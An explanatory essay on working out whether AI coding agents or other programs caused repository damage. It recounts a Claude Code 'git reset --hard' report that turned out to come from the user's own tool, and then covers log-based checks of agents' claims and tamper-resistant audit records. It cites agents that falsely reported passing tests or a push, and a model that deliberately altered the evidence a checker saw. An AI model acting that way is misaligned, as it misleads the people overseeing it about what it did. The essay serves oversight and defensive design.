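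In *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a Cursor user reports that subagents working in the same folder overwrote each other's edits. Git commands meant to repair the damage then wiped out earlier uncommitted work.

Sometimes damage has no single cause. *claude code ate my repo* describes ten Claude Code sessions that shared one Git index, the file that lists what will go into the next commit. The author places the damage between 03:29 and 03:33. While one session's command had briefly moved the index away, another session's command found no index and created a new one containing a single file. Process numbers could identify both sessions, but blaming either one alone would be misleading, because each command would have been harmless without the other.

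Giving each agent its own working copy prevents most of these collisions. Giving each agent its own user account also makes the account names in Git and the audit log far more informative.

### The repository that reset every ten minutes

On 29 March 2026, a developer using the name johnmathews opened issue 40710 in Claude Code's public issue tracker, blaming Claude Code for wiping out his changes. He had collected plenty of records. The report reached Hacker News the same day in a post by mthwsjc_, *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (2026). That command overwrites every file that Git tracks with the local copy of the server's version and discards uncommitted changes. According to the issue, Claude Code fetched the latest version and ran the command every ten minutes.

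The reflog showed more than 95 resets, and AIToolly's *Claude Code Bug Report* (2026) gives some of the times: 21:49:09, 21:59:09 and 22:09:09. Bob (2026), in *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent*, lists the remaining evidence and calls it thorough:

- The developer changed a tracked file, waited, and saw it revert.
- A file watcher reported lock files appearing in Git's folder at the moment of each reset.
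- Claude Code seemed to be the only program touching the repository, and process checks found no separate git process.
- Claude Code's compiled program contained functions for fetching from a server.

He later found that the cause was a tool he had built and left running for testing. Its settings pointed at his working folder, so each time it checked the server, it reset the folder to match.

Nearly all of his evidence was accurate, but nearly all of it was equally consistent with his own tool causing the resets. The reflog and the file watcher showed when the resets happened. Watching a file revert showed that they were still happening, but both programs were running at the time. The functions inside Claude Code showed that it could contact a Git server, as many programs can.

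The developer's mistake was in what he inferred from the process checks. He found no git process and reasonably guessed that the resets came from Git code built into another program. He then identified that program as Claude Code, although any program, including one he had written, can contain such code. A program that briefly opens the repository every ten minutes is also easy to miss when checking what is using it.

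He could not even be sure that no git process had run. He had checked every 0.1 seconds, and a commenter named kccqzy objected that git commands can finish faster than that. A reset can, but fetching from a server usually takes longer, so there may well have been no git process. kccqzy proposed replacing git with a wrapper that logs every call and then runs the real program. The wrapper would have caught a tool that called git but not one with Git code built in, while tracing the writes themselves would have caught both.

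Another commenter, Jarred, wrote that he had investigated and that Claude Code has no code that launches this command. That didn't quite rule out the reported behavior, because according to the issue, Claude Code performed the resets internally, without launching anything. Jarred also suggested that the developer had probably asked Claude to schedule the resets. He was right to doubt the report, but his own explanation was also wrong.

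The easiest test was to close Claude Code for half an hour. If the resets had continued, Claude Code would have been ruled out, unless it had left something running in the background. Pico (2026), in *Claude Code's git reset --hard Problem Is Bigger Than a Bug*, reports that the resets occurred within 36 hours, but 95 resets ten minutes apart account for only about 16. If the count was close to 95, the resets must have stopped for long stretches. Comparing those gaps in the reflog with the times when each program was running might have helped identify the program responsible.

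At the time of the report, the claim "Claude Code is resetting my repository" was unsupported. Claude Code was running, but nobody had shown that it wrote to the files. The discovery of the developer's tool contradicted the claim, but by then other sites had repeated it as fact. Pico, an AI agent according to the note under its post, argued that the developer was lucky to have a reflog to show what had happened. The reflog did show that, but Pico also treated it as proof of who had done it.

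Software companies can't settle such a dispute just by describing how their product should work. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, a user blames Cursor for stashing and resetting uncommitted work during an agent session. According to a reply on Cursor's forum, the product's checkpoints are separate from Git and don't use either command. That is evidence about the checkpoint feature, but it doesn't identify what ran the commands on that user's machine.

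### Checking attributions automatically

A program can do some of this work on every report an agent writes. It has to extract each claim about an action, work out which period the claim refers to, and search the log for a matching action.

*QUACK* (2026) studies agents playing a game in which some players, the Ducks, deceive the others. The researchers reconstruct every room an agent entered, including rooms it only passed through, and compare this with what the agent later told the group. They match each claim to a time window before checking it. Otherwise, "I was in the kitchen" could be marked false because the agent has since moved. A claim like "the formatter ran" needs to be matched to a time for the same reason.

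*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. The agent records each of its steps, and separate software logs every shell command before it runs, with the time and process number. A script then compares the two records. If a step has no logged call, the agent may have fabricated it. The agent may also have hidden a call that appears only in the log. In one deployment, the agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had asked for Ashburn. This check would catch an agent that omits its edit command from its record. It might miss the formatter, because a build program can start other programs without going through the shell.

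Some false claims are easy to detect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass", but every command it had run only searched the text of the test files. Another claimed to have pushed its changes to the server, but its log contained no push. Both are cases of false credit, which a checker can detect by noticing that the necessary command is missing. False blame can be harder to detect, because a blamed program that did make the change may still leave no trace in the agent's log.

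When false attributions are rare, even a good checker produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 attributions, of which 1% are false. It catches 90% of the false ones and wrongly flags 2% of the true ones. That gives 90 correct flags out of 100 false attributions, and 198 wrong flags out of 9,900 true ones. The share of flags that are correct is

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{90}{90 + 198} \approx 0.31.$$

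In about seven out of ten flagged cases, the agent would have told the truth. But an unflagged attribution is very likely to be true, since only 10 of the 9,712 are false.

The result depends heavily on how common false attributions are. If programmers run the checker only on claims they already doubt, and one in ten of those is false, about 83% of the same checker's flags are correct. A second check of the flagged claims also helps. If it catches 90% of the false attributions that reach it and wrongly confirms the flags on 5% of the true ones, about 81 correct flags and 10 wrong ones remain, so 89% are correct. However, the two checks together miss 19 false attributions, compared with 10 for the first check alone. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but two checkers reading the same incomplete log will tend to be wrong about the same cases.

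Many of a checker's wrong flags would probably come from treating unsupported claims as contradicted. If an agent blames a formatter and the log doesn't cover formatters, the checker should report the claim as undecided. It can flag a claim only when the log shows that another writer made the change or proves that the tool was absent.

### Why the agent must not write the record

A log that the agent can change is no better as evidence than the agent's own account. Even an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone can be confused about its edit and repeat the mistake in its notes. At least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, has deliberately altered the evidence shown to a checker, planning to fill the checker's view with clean output.

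Brueckner and colleagues give their agent no tool for writing to the log, which the application produces by monitoring the agent's actions. But the log is a plain-text file in the project folder, and the agent can run shell commands, so the log's protection depends on whether the software also blocks those commands from accessing it. The design in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* protects the log better because the agent's user account doesn't have permission to write to the log folder.

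Cryptography can make later tampering visible. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Someone with full access could still recalculate the whole chain, so *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends that investigators check it against keys and a saved checkpoint that another party holds. In tests that Nian and colleagues cite, intercepting each tool call, checking it and signing a record of it added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds.

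Even a perfect chain can't reveal an event that was never added to it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore recommends checking a log for completeness against a second record that the agent doesn't write. *Proof of Execution* (2026) treats a write that is missing from the log as a failure of the log, not as evidence that the agent followed the rules.

The two records should also come from different levels of the system. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that captures an agent's exchanges with its model, tools and files, and notes that the recorder doesn't replace systems that track activity across the whole computer. For the build that starts a formatter, the agent's recorder would contain the build command, and the system's log could link the formatter's write to that command.

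None of these records can show why the agent chose 300. The log would look the same whether the agent judged five minutes to be right or meant to write 30 and added a zero. The Singapore Consensus recommends logging an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. The logged reasoning is useful evidence, but it is still the model's own account. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* does not try to verify it. An earlier paper on the recorder described above, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), leaves the model's internal reasoning out of its scope.

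Logs can narrow down why the agent later blamed the formatter, if the harness also saves the exact input it sent with the programmer's question. That input shows whether the agent could still read its own tool call when it answered.
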